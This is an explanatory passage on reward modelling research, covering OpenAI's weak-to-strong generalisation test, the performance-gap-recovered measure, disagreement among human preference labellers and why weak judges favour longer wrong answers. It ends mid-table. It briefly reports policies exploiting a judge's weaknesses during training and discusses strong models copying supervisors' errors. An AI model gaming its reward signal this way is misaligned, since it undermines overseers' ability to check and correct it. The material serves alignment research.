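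The experiment also included policies larger than their judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best ratings when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but with a 4-billion verdict-only judge, the 8-billion policy peaked near the end of training.

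## The 2023 OpenAI test of weak labels on reward modelling

In 2023 a team at OpenAI tested how well a reward model learns from a labeller less capable than itself. They trained a large model to compare chatbot answers using labels from a much smaller model, and it ended up only slightly better at the task than the small model. The same procedure worked far better on standard language benchmarks.

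*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) is about supervising future systems. People cannot reliably check a million lines of complicated code, so anyone who compares two programs of that size for a reward model will be a weak supervisor. Nobody could test such supervision directly in 2023, because the test needs a model that surpasses its human supervisors. The team therefore used a small language model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman system.

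The larger model might learn to reproduce the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, since doing so minimises the loss. But a model that can write complicated code presumably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to indicate which part of its existing knowledge the developers want it to use, and the model could get pairs right that its supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

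### How the experiment worked

All the models belonged to one series, which shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. They were base models, which OpenAI had trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The series did not include GPT-2 itself, so the paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model of roughly GPT-2's ability.

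For reward modelling, the team used comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. They trained a small model on the human labels for half of the comparisons and used it to give soft labels to the other half. They then trained a larger base model, the student, on those soft labels alone, and another copy of the base model on human labels to set the performance ceiling. Le and colleagues later followed the same procedure.

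The team trained each reward model for a single pass through its training data, then measured how often it agreed with human labels on test pairs. They repeated this for many combinations of supervisor and student size.

The team also ran the same kind of experiment on language benchmarks and chess puzzles. It converted 22 benchmarks, on subjects such as common sense, ethics and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to give the best first move.

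### The performance gap recovered

To compare tasks with different levels of difficulty, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy on the test set. Suppose the weak supervisor picks the preferred answer in 60% of pairs, the student in 61.5% and the ceiling in 75%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 15 percentage points and the student closes 1.5 of them, so PGR is 10%. A student as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

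### Results on the three tasks

With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, students beat their supervisors in almost every combination, but by very different margins.

| Task | PGR | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks (median) | above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | falls |
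| ChatGPT reward modelling | usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | stays low |

The reward-modelling result held even when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student. In chess, however, a large size gap was the main obstacle, and narrowing it helped a great deal.

The accuracies behind these percentages appear only in plots. In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the accuracy axis for reward modelling runs from 60% to 72% and covers every model from the smallest supervisor to the best model trained on human labels. Even that best model disagreed with the human label on more than a quarter of the pairs, much like the InstructGPT reward models. The gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model trained on human labels could not exceed about 12 points, so a PGR of 10% meant a gain of at most about 1.2 points.

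Even the smallest weak supervisors agreed with people on roughly 60% of pairs or more, within about 12 points of the best model in the experiment. By comparison, the accuracy axis for chess runs from 0 to 100%.

### Students learned the supervisor's mistakes

A student that had unlimited data and fit the weak labels perfectly would copy its supervisor exactly, and PGR would be 0. The student can do better than its supervisor only if it doesn't fit the labels completely. Burns and colleagues looked for this by testing students against human labels throughout training.

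The student's accuracy usually rose throughout training if the supervisor was close to it in size. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Most of this decline came before any example was repeated, so the student must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new pairs.

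Stopping each run at its best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, a modest gain equal to 0.6 points of accuracy when the gap is 12 points. A developer with only a weak supervisor could not do this, because finding the best point requires the true labels. The team calls the method "cheating" and uses it only to estimate how much overfitting reduces performance. The estimate may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy test results tends to overstate true performance.

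Another way to detect copying is to count how often the student and the supervisor choose the same answer. On all three tasks they agreed noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, so the student had to be repeating some of its errors. In the reward-modelling plots the axis for agreement starts at 70%, even for the pairs that the supervisor labelled wrongly. A student that repeats most of its supervisor's mistakes cannot improve on it by much. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of pairs, and the student agrees with 90% of its correct labels and 81% of its wrong ones. With only two answers to choose from, rejecting a wrong label means choosing correctly, so the student's accuracy is

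0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 61.6%

If the student agreed with only half of the wrong labels, its accuracy would be 74%. The student can follow the supervisor closely and still be more accurate than it, as long as the two disagree mainly where the supervisor is wrong.

### Attempts to recover more of the gap

The team tried several ways of raising PGR. One was bootstrapping, an old idea in alignment research. The weak supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels new data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strong student. With two intermediate models, bootstrapping clearly improved the chess results, especially for the largest students, but it gave no improvement in preliminary experiments on reward modelling.

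Burns and colleagues attribute this to how PGR varied with the difference in model size. In chess, PGR was much higher for small differences than for large ones, so a chain of small steps helped. In reward modelling, PGR was low regardless of the difference.

That explanation is probably incomplete. If the supervisor starts at 60% and each step recovers 10% of the gap to the next model's ceiling, students with ceilings of 65%, 70% and 75% reach 60.5%, 61.5% and 62.8%. A single direct step to the largest model reaches only 61.5%, so the chain should have produced a small benefit. The test found none, which suggests either that the benefit was too small to detect or that later steps recovered less than the first, perhaps because each student passed on the errors it had learned.

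Generative fine-tuning worked better. Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the next token in the conversations and answers from the comparison data, with the preference labels removed. The text included the answers that human raters had ranked worst, so this step did not directly reveal which answers people preferred. The idea came from earlier work on online reviews, in which a language model trained only to predict text developed a clear internal representation of whether a review was positive. Training on chatbot answers might likewise make their quality more prominent in the student's internal representations, and so easier to elicit with weak labels.

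The extra step also improved models trained on human labels, so the team applied it to the ceiling models before calculating PGR. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points against this higher ceiling. In the main comparison, only the students and ceiling models had the extra step, so they may have benefited only from training on text the supervisors had not seen. The team therefore tested a version in which the supervisors also had the extra step, and PGR improved there too.

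Part of the gain may still have come from information a weak supervisor could not have supplied. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, and learning to imitate them may have taught the student what a good answer looks like. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with answers from weaker models only.

The gains from generative fine-tuning and ideal stopping were additive, together bringing PGR to about 30–40%, which the team describes as competitive with the other two tasks. This comparison makes reward modelling look better than it was, because the figure depends on true labels to choose the stopping point, while the largest students often passed 50% on the language benchmarks without them. A change to the loss function that helped greatly on those benchmarks did not help with reward modelling. According to OpenAI's announcement of the research,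 *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

The headline figure of 10% comes from base models, but most projects build their reward models from a language model that has already learned to write answers. That training is similar to generative fine-tuning, so a PGR of 20–30% may be a better estimate of what weak labels would achieve in a typical project, though most of the gap would still remain.

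### Label accuracy and student gain are different quantities

It is easy to read a PGR of 10% as a statement about the quality of the weak labels. PGR measures only how far the student gets beyond its supervisor, as a share of the distance it could have covered. Some invented accuracies show how the two can diverge:

| Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.5% | 75% | 10% |
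| 72% | 72.3% | 75% | 10% |
| 60% | 73.5% | 75% | 90% |
| 74% | 74% | 75% | 0% |

The supervisor at 74% has a PGR of 0 but still trains a better reward model than the supervisor at 60% with a PGR of 90%, so a developer should prefer it despite its lower PGR.

The same reversal occurs in real data. In an image-recognition experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, to label pictures for two stronger vision models. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test pictures. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. The second student was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its gap, because its ceiling was much higher.

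Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of why a supervisor's accuracy does not determine what its student gains. They study students that are linear, a much simpler case than fine-tuning a whole network, and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. In the basic case, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it is not. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second:

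student's error = error it would have with true labels + inherited part

gain over the supervisor = filtered part − error it would have with true labels

Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Weak supervision therefore helps in the first and does harm in the second. For instance, a student whose error with true labels would be 2 ends at 3 if it inherits 1 of the supervisor's 5 units of error, and at 6 if it inherits 4.

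Even with more unlabelled data, a developer can't always tell whether the student will gain or lose. In another of their examples, a supervisor's student gains 3 units in one world and loses 1 in the other, although everything the developer can observe without true labels is identical in both. These results don't carry over directly to reward models, which use a different loss and are far from linear. But they do rule out any general argument from "the labels are 62% accurate" to "the student will gain little", or the reverse.

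The accuracies plotted for the OpenAI experiment show that small models labelled preferences less accurately than large ones, by at most about 12 points. The PGR shows that large models trained on those labels made little use of their additional capability. The second finding is more surprising, because large models on the language benchmarks also learned from flawed labels and often recovered half of the gap.

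### Limits of the measure

PGR becomes unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, because the formula divides by the gap between them. A 1-point error in the student's measured accuracy shifts PGR by about 7 percentage points when the gap is 15 points, and by about 33 when the gap is 3.

A given uncertainty in accuracy produces a larger uncertainty in PGR when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is smaller. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student with an accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 points on a text classification task, against a ceiling of 89.8%, and a PGR of 42.1% ± 4.2 points. Those figures imply a gap of about 21 points. With the same 0.9-point uncertainty in accuracy, the uncertainty in PGR would be 7.5 points if the gap were 12 points, and 18 if it were 5.

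When PGR is low, errors in the supervisor's measured accuracy affect it almost as much as errors in the student's, because the supervisor's accuracy is subtracted from both the student's accuracy and the ceiling. If the supervisor in the first worked example had scored 61% instead of 60%, PGR would have been 3.6% instead of 10%. Raising the ceiling by one point would have lowered PGR only to 9.4%.

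Any single value of performance gap recovered (PGR) in the reward-modelling experiment is rough because the gaps were at most 12 points, so the difference between 10% and 15% for one pair of models may mean nothing. The general finding that PGR was low is more reliable because it held across many combinations of supervisor and student.

Imperfect human labels in the test set are another possible source of trouble, though random errors do less damage than one might expect. If a share ε of the test labels is wrong at random, a model's measured accuracy is

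ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

If ε is 20% and the true accuracies are 70% for the supervisor, 72% for the student and 90% for the ceiling, the measured accuracies are 62%, 63.2% and 74%. PGR is 10% either way, because the errors shrink the gain and the gap by the same factor. Random errors in the test labels make PGR noisier but not systematically lower, so they can't by themselves explain the poor result. Errors that follow a pattern could explain it if the weak and strong models learned the pattern to different degrees.

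PGR also doesn't account for another option the developer may have, which is to train the strong model directly on the true labels used to train the weak supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical study, adds a comparison with the directly trained model. If that model does better than the student, using a weak supervisor loses accuracy and wastes computing power.

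Training through a weak supervisor was almost certainly unnecessary in the OpenAI experiment, because the supervisor's half of the data held about as many human labels as the student's half, and a large model trained directly on it should have come close to the ceiling. The procedure makes sense only as a simulation of a future in which nobody can supply the better labels. Calculating PGR also requires those labels, so a developer in that future could not use it to check whether weak supervision had worked.

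### Why reward modelling did worse

Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language benchmarks and reward modelling as an open question. In the conference version, they suggest that pretrained base models may not naturally represent the comparison between two answers prominently. A base model is trained on many passages in which a statement is true or a review is favourable, but predicting its training text depends less on which of two chatbot replies a contractor would choose. The benefit from generative fine-tuning fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, since information from the better answers in the data could have produced the same benefit.

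The training procedures also differed. On the language benchmarks, the team trained models for two passes through the data and stopped student training early based on agreement with held-out weak labels, which requires no true labels. They trained reward models for one pass with no early stopping. This probably accounts for little of the difference in PGR. On the benchmarks, ideal stopping gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than stopping by the weak labels, so stopping by the weak labels added roughly 5 points. In reward modelling, even ideal stopping added only about 5 points, far too little to raise PGR from 10% to 50%.

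Another possibility is that the abilities tested by the benchmarks were unusually easy to elicit. The largest models could solve many of the tasks after reading only five examples in a prompt, without any fine-tuning. If a strong model can already do a task almost unaided, weak labels need to do little more than indicate which task it is. If so, the benchmark results overstate how well weak labels work, and the reward modelling results may be closer to what one should expect when the strong model's knowledge is harder to elicit. The experiment did not test this directly.

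OpenAI released code alongside the paper, but outsiders could not repeat the test exactly because the ChatGPT comparisons and the base models from the GPT-4 series are private. Later researchers have had to use public preference data and other models, so a different result would not necessarily mean that the original was wrong.

The team also did not train a policy on the scores, so a student that gained only 1 point over its supervisor might have produced a policy that was much better, about the same or worse. Burns and colleagues left this to future work, asking whether a reward model with a high PGR would remain reliable once reinforcement learning began to exploit its errors.

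The experiment did not include a policy, so its results are weaker evidence about RLHF as a whole. The 2023 paper stated among its main findings that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". The 2024 version changed "will likely" to "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment tested only one component of RLHF and used other models in place of people. The models it tested were also well below human level in many respects.

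### Small models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues identify two ways their experiment may be easier than the problem it represents. They call the first imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. If people label such a model's answers, it could fit the labels by predicting what a human labeller would choose, errors included, without using its own better judgement. The strong students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small language models.

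The students' behaviour supports this concern. On every task, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels and were trained to do so. Small models' errors seem hard for large models to copy. Human errors may be much easier to copy. If so, the experiment's gains, which were already small for reward modelling, overstate what human labels would achieve with a superhuman student.

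The other difference is pretraining leakage. The strong models were pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and probably on some discussions of the benchmark questions. Humans had therefore already demonstrated the models' abilities in writing. A superhuman model might instead acquire its knowledge through reinforcement learning or by finding patterns that no human has described, and that knowledge might be harder to elicit with weak labels.

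The image experiment shows that weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't require leakage. The two stronger student models had learned from pictures without category labels, so their pretraining contained no examples of the task, yet they recovered about 40% and 60% of the gap. But classifying pictures is very different from judging chatbot answers, and the experiment can't show how much leakage contributed to the language results.

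Both differences make the results look better than they otherwise might. A small network and a tired or underinformed person may also mislabel different pairs, so their errors could differ in ways that are harder to predict. The team proposed testing this with people as the weak supervisors, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds label data for the strongest models, or adults label data in fields they do not know.

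## Disagreement among the human labels themselves

The OpenAI test treated the human labels as correct, but two people comparing the same pair of chatbot answers typically disagree on a quarter to a third of pairs. Some disagreements are mistakes, but many arise because the answers are good in different ways or are about equally good. The weak labels might therefore have looked poor in 2023 partly because the team had only unreliable human labels to judge them by.

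### Why a pair may have no better answer

Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers six qualities to look for in a summary, including accuracy, clarity and brevity. The instructions listed them roughly in order of importance but gave no fixed rule for trading one off against another. In one Reddit post from the data, a woman dreaded shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Summary A conveyed her general anxiety but added a doubt about trying on dresses that was not in her post. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, leaving out most of the post. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

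Helpfulness and safety can conflict more sharply, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous request may also be the most harmful. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for the two qualities. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, though models trained on both did well. Developers can also change priorities within a project. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

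*Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with each other 61.7% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Separating the questions removed some of the disagreement, but people still differed on about a third of pairs on each quality.

Agreement also depends on how similar the two answers are. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other about 80% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a model trained to imitate people, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. Developers need many comparisons between answers from the same policy, because they want to know which of those answers to reinforce.

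Close pairs are hard for reward models too. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they tested only on pairs in which both answers scored highly. They suggest that sophisticated answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contains few of them, and that two good answers tend to have similar scores.

### How often labellers agree

The usual measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two people make the same choice. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, uses a variant that compares each annotator's choice with those of the other three people who judged the same pair.

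| Source | Who judged the pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | two labellers | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | a labeller and a researcher | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | labellers who supplied the training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | labellers from outside that group | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | a crowdworker and a researcher | about 63% |
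| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.7% |
| *HREF* | one annotator and the others | 67.0% |

These percentages partly reflect how each team ran its project. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to match the researchers' judgement. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Their figure comes from about 320 pairs. They suspect these pairs were harder than average, because their reward model also did several points worse on them. Agreement also varied with the type of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across the 11 categories of instruction in *HREF*.

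High agreement doesn't prove that labels are good, since labellers who always chose the longer answer would agree every time. The InstructGPT labellers who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, more than those who had passed it.

Some disagreement goes away when people talk. The summarisation researchers agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed. They may have pointed out details that a colleague had missed, or settled on a shared taste. Taking the most common choice of three labellers also raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if everyone made independent errors at the same rate.

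In newer datasets, labellers often rate how much better one answer is than the other, and their agreement is reported as a weighted Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the labellers reach, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version penalises large differences, such as "A is much better" against "B is much better", more than small ones. When labellers only pick the better of two answers, and pick each equally often overall, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

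Two analyses of recent data appear to contradict each other on how much annotators agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a weighted kappa of 0.268 in MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.890 for more than 40,000 pairs, which seems to indicate near-perfect agreement.

Most of the difference probably comes from when each team measured agreement. The HelpSteer3 team collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. It calculated kappa after this filtering, which can produce agreement even among random labels. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always pick the same answer, and keeping only those three would give perfect agreement. The effect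 is weaker on a scale with more than two options, but it still raises agreement. The team also recruited people with relevant degrees or programming experience for the specialist subjects, so some of the agreement may be real.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset also from Nvidia, shows the effect of such steps more clearly. At least three people rated each answer for helpfulness, with an initial kappa of 0.465. Kappa rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified their guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings, then to 0.791 after they dropped the answers that still divided people. By then they had excluded about half the ratings. When Zhang and colleagues restored the ratings for the divisive pairs and converted them into preferences, kappa was 0.389.

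Filtering can still help, because it removes careless labels along with honest differences of opinion. But when Stiennon and colleagues left out low-confidence labels, their reward model became less accurate, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help.

### What people disagree about

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, sorts the causes into the material (an ambiguous text, for example), the task (unclear instructions) and the annotators (their tastes, backgrounds and mistakes). It also separates systematic variation from random variation, because a reward model can learn only from variation that follows a pattern.

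Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divisive if labellers preferred different answers and at least one felt more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely reasons for each split, often more than one per pair.

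| Likely reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Labellers may disagree when a prompt leaves unclear what the user wants. For example, when one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both were valid readings of the request. Similarly, someone who asks whether to give a gold or a silver necklace may want a 50-word answer or a 350-word one, and a labeller can only guess which.

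The team concludes that most divisive labels reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible but not certain, because the researchers inferred the reasons from the answers and did not ask the labellers. Someone who overlooked a factual error and someone who preferred a shorter answer can give the same label. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the reasons, with a kappa just under 0.6.

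In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by contrast, labellers rarely mentioned style when explaining their choices. A language model sorted their short written justifications by topic. About 90% mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The guidelines had told labellers to concentrate on substance, and the team takes the low figure as a sign that this worked. It may also mean that people who like an answer's style justify their choice by its content. This result is compatible with the earlier finding if style matters mainly on pairs that labellers disagree about.

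Most training pipelines record only the majority's choice, so a pair that divides five labellers three to two gets the same hard label as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such labels and found that the models favoured one answer on divisive pairs about as strongly as on pairs where everyone agreed. Training on every individual label did not fix this. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, instead of one number, was better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones.

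This overconfidence affects the policy. If 55% of people want a long answer and 45% a short one, an accurate reward model would score the two only 0.2 points apart, and a policy trained on those scores would still give both. If the reward model scored them 2 points apart, the policy would learn to write long answers almost every time.

### Whether label noise explains the low PGR

In the OpenAI test, reward modelling had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 10%, far lower than the language benchmarks. Its labels were also less reliable, which may have caused the low PGR.

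Agreement rates give a rough idea of how noisy the labels were. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each labeller independently gets it wrong with probability ε. Two labellers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Agreement of 73%, typical of OpenAI's early projects, implies an ε of about 16%. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found implies an ε of about 25%.

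Noise lowers the measured accuracies, so with an ε of 16%, even a perfect reward model would match only 84% of the test labels. Burns and colleagues did not report how noisy the ChatGPT comparisons were, but if they were as noisy as the earlier data, the best model's score of at most 72% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 82%. Noise would then account for 10 of the 28 points between that model's score and 100%.

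Random errors in the test labels don't change PGR, because they shrink the student's gain over the supervisor and the gap between supervisor and ceiling by the same factor. When ε is 25%, true accuracies of 70% for the supervisor, 72% for the student and 90% for the ceiling are measured as 60%, 61% and 70%, and PGR stays at 10%.

Label noise makes performance gap recovered (PGR) harder to measure. On a test of 1,000 pairs, chance alone gives the student's accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points. This makes PGR uncertain by about 7 points if the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is 20 points, and by about 15 if the gap is 10. An experimenter would need nearly five times as many test pairs to measure PGR as precisely as with perfect labels.

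Label noise is concentrated on close pairs, but the calculation assumes that it falls equally on all pairs. This assumption can bias PGR if the student improves mainly on one type of pair. Suppose half the test pairs are clear, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are close, with 45% wrong, for an average that is still 25%. The supervisor is right on 80% of clear pairs and 60% of close ones, and the ceiling model is right on 98% of clear pairs and 82% of close ones.

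| Student on clear pairs | Student on close pairs | True PGR | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.8% | 62.2% | 10% | 10% |
| 84% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 64% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 11% |

In the last row, a student that recovered half of the gap appears to have recovered only 11%, so noise could in principle hide a good result. But this student learned nothing about the clear pairs and nearly everything about the close ones, which is implausible for a real model. The noise levels in the example are also extreme. The agreement rates of 80% and 65% among the summarisation researchers imply that about 11% of labels are wrong on easier pairs and 23% on harder ones. With those values, the same student would have a measured PGR of 42%. Individual pairs vary more than these two averages, so the bias could be somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to reduce a true PGR of 50% to a measured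 10%.

The calculation also treats the ceiling model's accuracy as fixed, although that model learns from noisy labels too. If cleaner labels raised the ceiling in the first example from 90% to 95%, the student's 2-point gain would be 8% of the gap instead of 10%. So for a given supervisor and student, noise in the ceiling model's training labels inflates PGR.

Shared habits among the labellers could have the opposite effect. If they favoured a certain format, for example, the ceiling model could learn this directly from their labels and score higher on a test labelled by the same people. The student would learn it only to the extent that the supervisor's labels reflected it. For scale, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data about 3 points better than those of other labellers. Taking 3 points off a 12-point gap would raise a PGR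 of 10% to about 13%.

Noise in the human labels therefore explains part of the low accuracy on preference data and much of the uncertainty in each PGR value, but not why the students gained so little.

### Recording how strong a preference is

If close pairs cause much of the disagreement, a reward model might benefit from information about which pairs are close. Ordinary training data doesn't include it. Labels from many people on the same pair could provide it, but most projects collect only one label per pair.

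*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds preference strength to the training loss. It uses an outside signal of strength to sort small groups of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences a larger gap between their two scores. Only the order within a group matters, so the signal need not be a precise measurement. For instance, if the signal is the time people take to choose, the method compares each person's quick decisions with their own slow ones.

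For two comparisons with score gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first preference is the stronger one, the model maximises

P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero. Ranking it last pushes both gaps to be positive. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If the gaps are 2 for the strong preference and 0.5 for the weak one, P is 0.46 and the loss is 0.78. If the gaps are swapped, P is 0.14 and the loss is 1.93. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases because it does not depend on which preference is stronger.

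The team tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and averaging results over 30 runs. Each pair in MultiPref has labels from two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers. The dataset also records whether each preference was slight or clear and how long the labeller took. The team trained on one randomly chosen label per pair, as in a typical project, and added the strength signal.

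| Training method | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no strength signal | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four labellers | 55.6 |
| Strength stated by the labeller | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random order | 47.7 |

Using agreement among labellers raised the score by 3 points, which suggests that a split vote carries information about how close two answers are. Labellers' own ratings of preference strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues note that such self-reports are noisy. Most preferences were also slight, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one of a different strength and added nothing to the ranking.

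Ordering preferences by response time, as a measure of their strength, did no better than ordering them at random, and both did worse than leaving strength out. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, but the times recorded for MultiPref also included rating separate qualities and writing justifications. The method may work better with a simpler labelling task, though the team did not test that on language models.

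With the agreement signal, the reward model matched the full Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four labels instead of one, so the total number of labels was about 2.8 times as large. The agreement method also uses information from all four labellers, while the Bradley–Terry model learns from one, so some of the gain might come from having more labels. The experiment doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed budget would do better to collect four labels on one pair or single labels on four pairs.

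## Why a weak judge picks the worse answer

Competent labellers often disagree because they value different things, but on many other pairs one answer is worse because it contains a mistake. A labeller who misses the mistake may prefer that answer, and weak labellers miss more mistakes than strong ones. When weak labellers can't tell which answer is right, they tend to judge by surface features such as length, so their errors follow a pattern.

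### What a judge has to do

A judge has to work out what the user wants, check the claims and steps in each answer, and decide how much the faults matter. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a user asks for its original price. A short answer reads "£100, because £80 is 80% of £100." A long answer has a heading, an explanation of how discounts work and a list of numbered steps, and concludes that the coat originally cost £96. Its only error is adding 20% of the sale price instead of 20% of the original.

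A judge that checks the result by taking 20% off £96 gets £76.80 and rejects the long answer. A judge that can't find the error sees two plausible answers and picks the long one because it contains much more explanation. That would be a reasonable choice if both were correct.

Suppose a judge finds the error with probability d, and otherwise picks the longer answer with probability c. When the longer answer is the wrong one, the judge's accuracy is

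d + (1 − d)(1 − c)

The table uses c = 70% for both judges. When the two answers look alike, a judge that misses the error has to guess.

| Judge | Longer answer is wrong | Answers look alike | Longer answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of errors | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Finds 20% of errors | 44% | 60% | 76% |

Both judges have the same bias toward longer answers, but the strong judge rarely has to rely on it. When the longer answer is wrong, the weak judge picks the better answer less than half the time.

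The formula assumes that a judge who finds an error always rejects the answer, which is optimistic. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Feuer and colleagues in which language-model judges often ignored correctness when rating quality. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging answers in a fixed order of priority, first by whether they do what the user asked, then by whether they are correct, and only then by style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", because the second answer is true but ignores the question.

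### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer is easier than producing one when a judge can test it without already knowing the right answer. Finding a proof may take an original idea, but checking one only requires seeing that each line follows from the lines before. Similarly, a judge can run a program on test cases and reject it if any test fails.

Approving an answer takes more work than rejecting it. If a long answer makes 20 claims and one is false, a judge with time to check five of them at random will find the error only 25% of the time.

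Omissions are especially hard for a weak judge to catch because there is no false statement to find. An answer about taking two medicines together might leave out a dangerous interaction even though every sentence in it is true, and the judge will notice only if they already know about the interaction. Catching a subtle factual error, such as the wrong year for a minor treaty, also takes prior knowledge unless the judge can look up the fact. In such cases, judging an answer takes about as much knowledge as writing a good one.

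Tan and colleagues compared how well models judge answers with how well they solve the same questions. They collected hard questions with known answers in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one for each, which gave 350 pairs. Judges saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to pick the correct answer. The researchers counted contradictory verdicts as errors, and also asked the same models to solve the questions themselves.

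| Model | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
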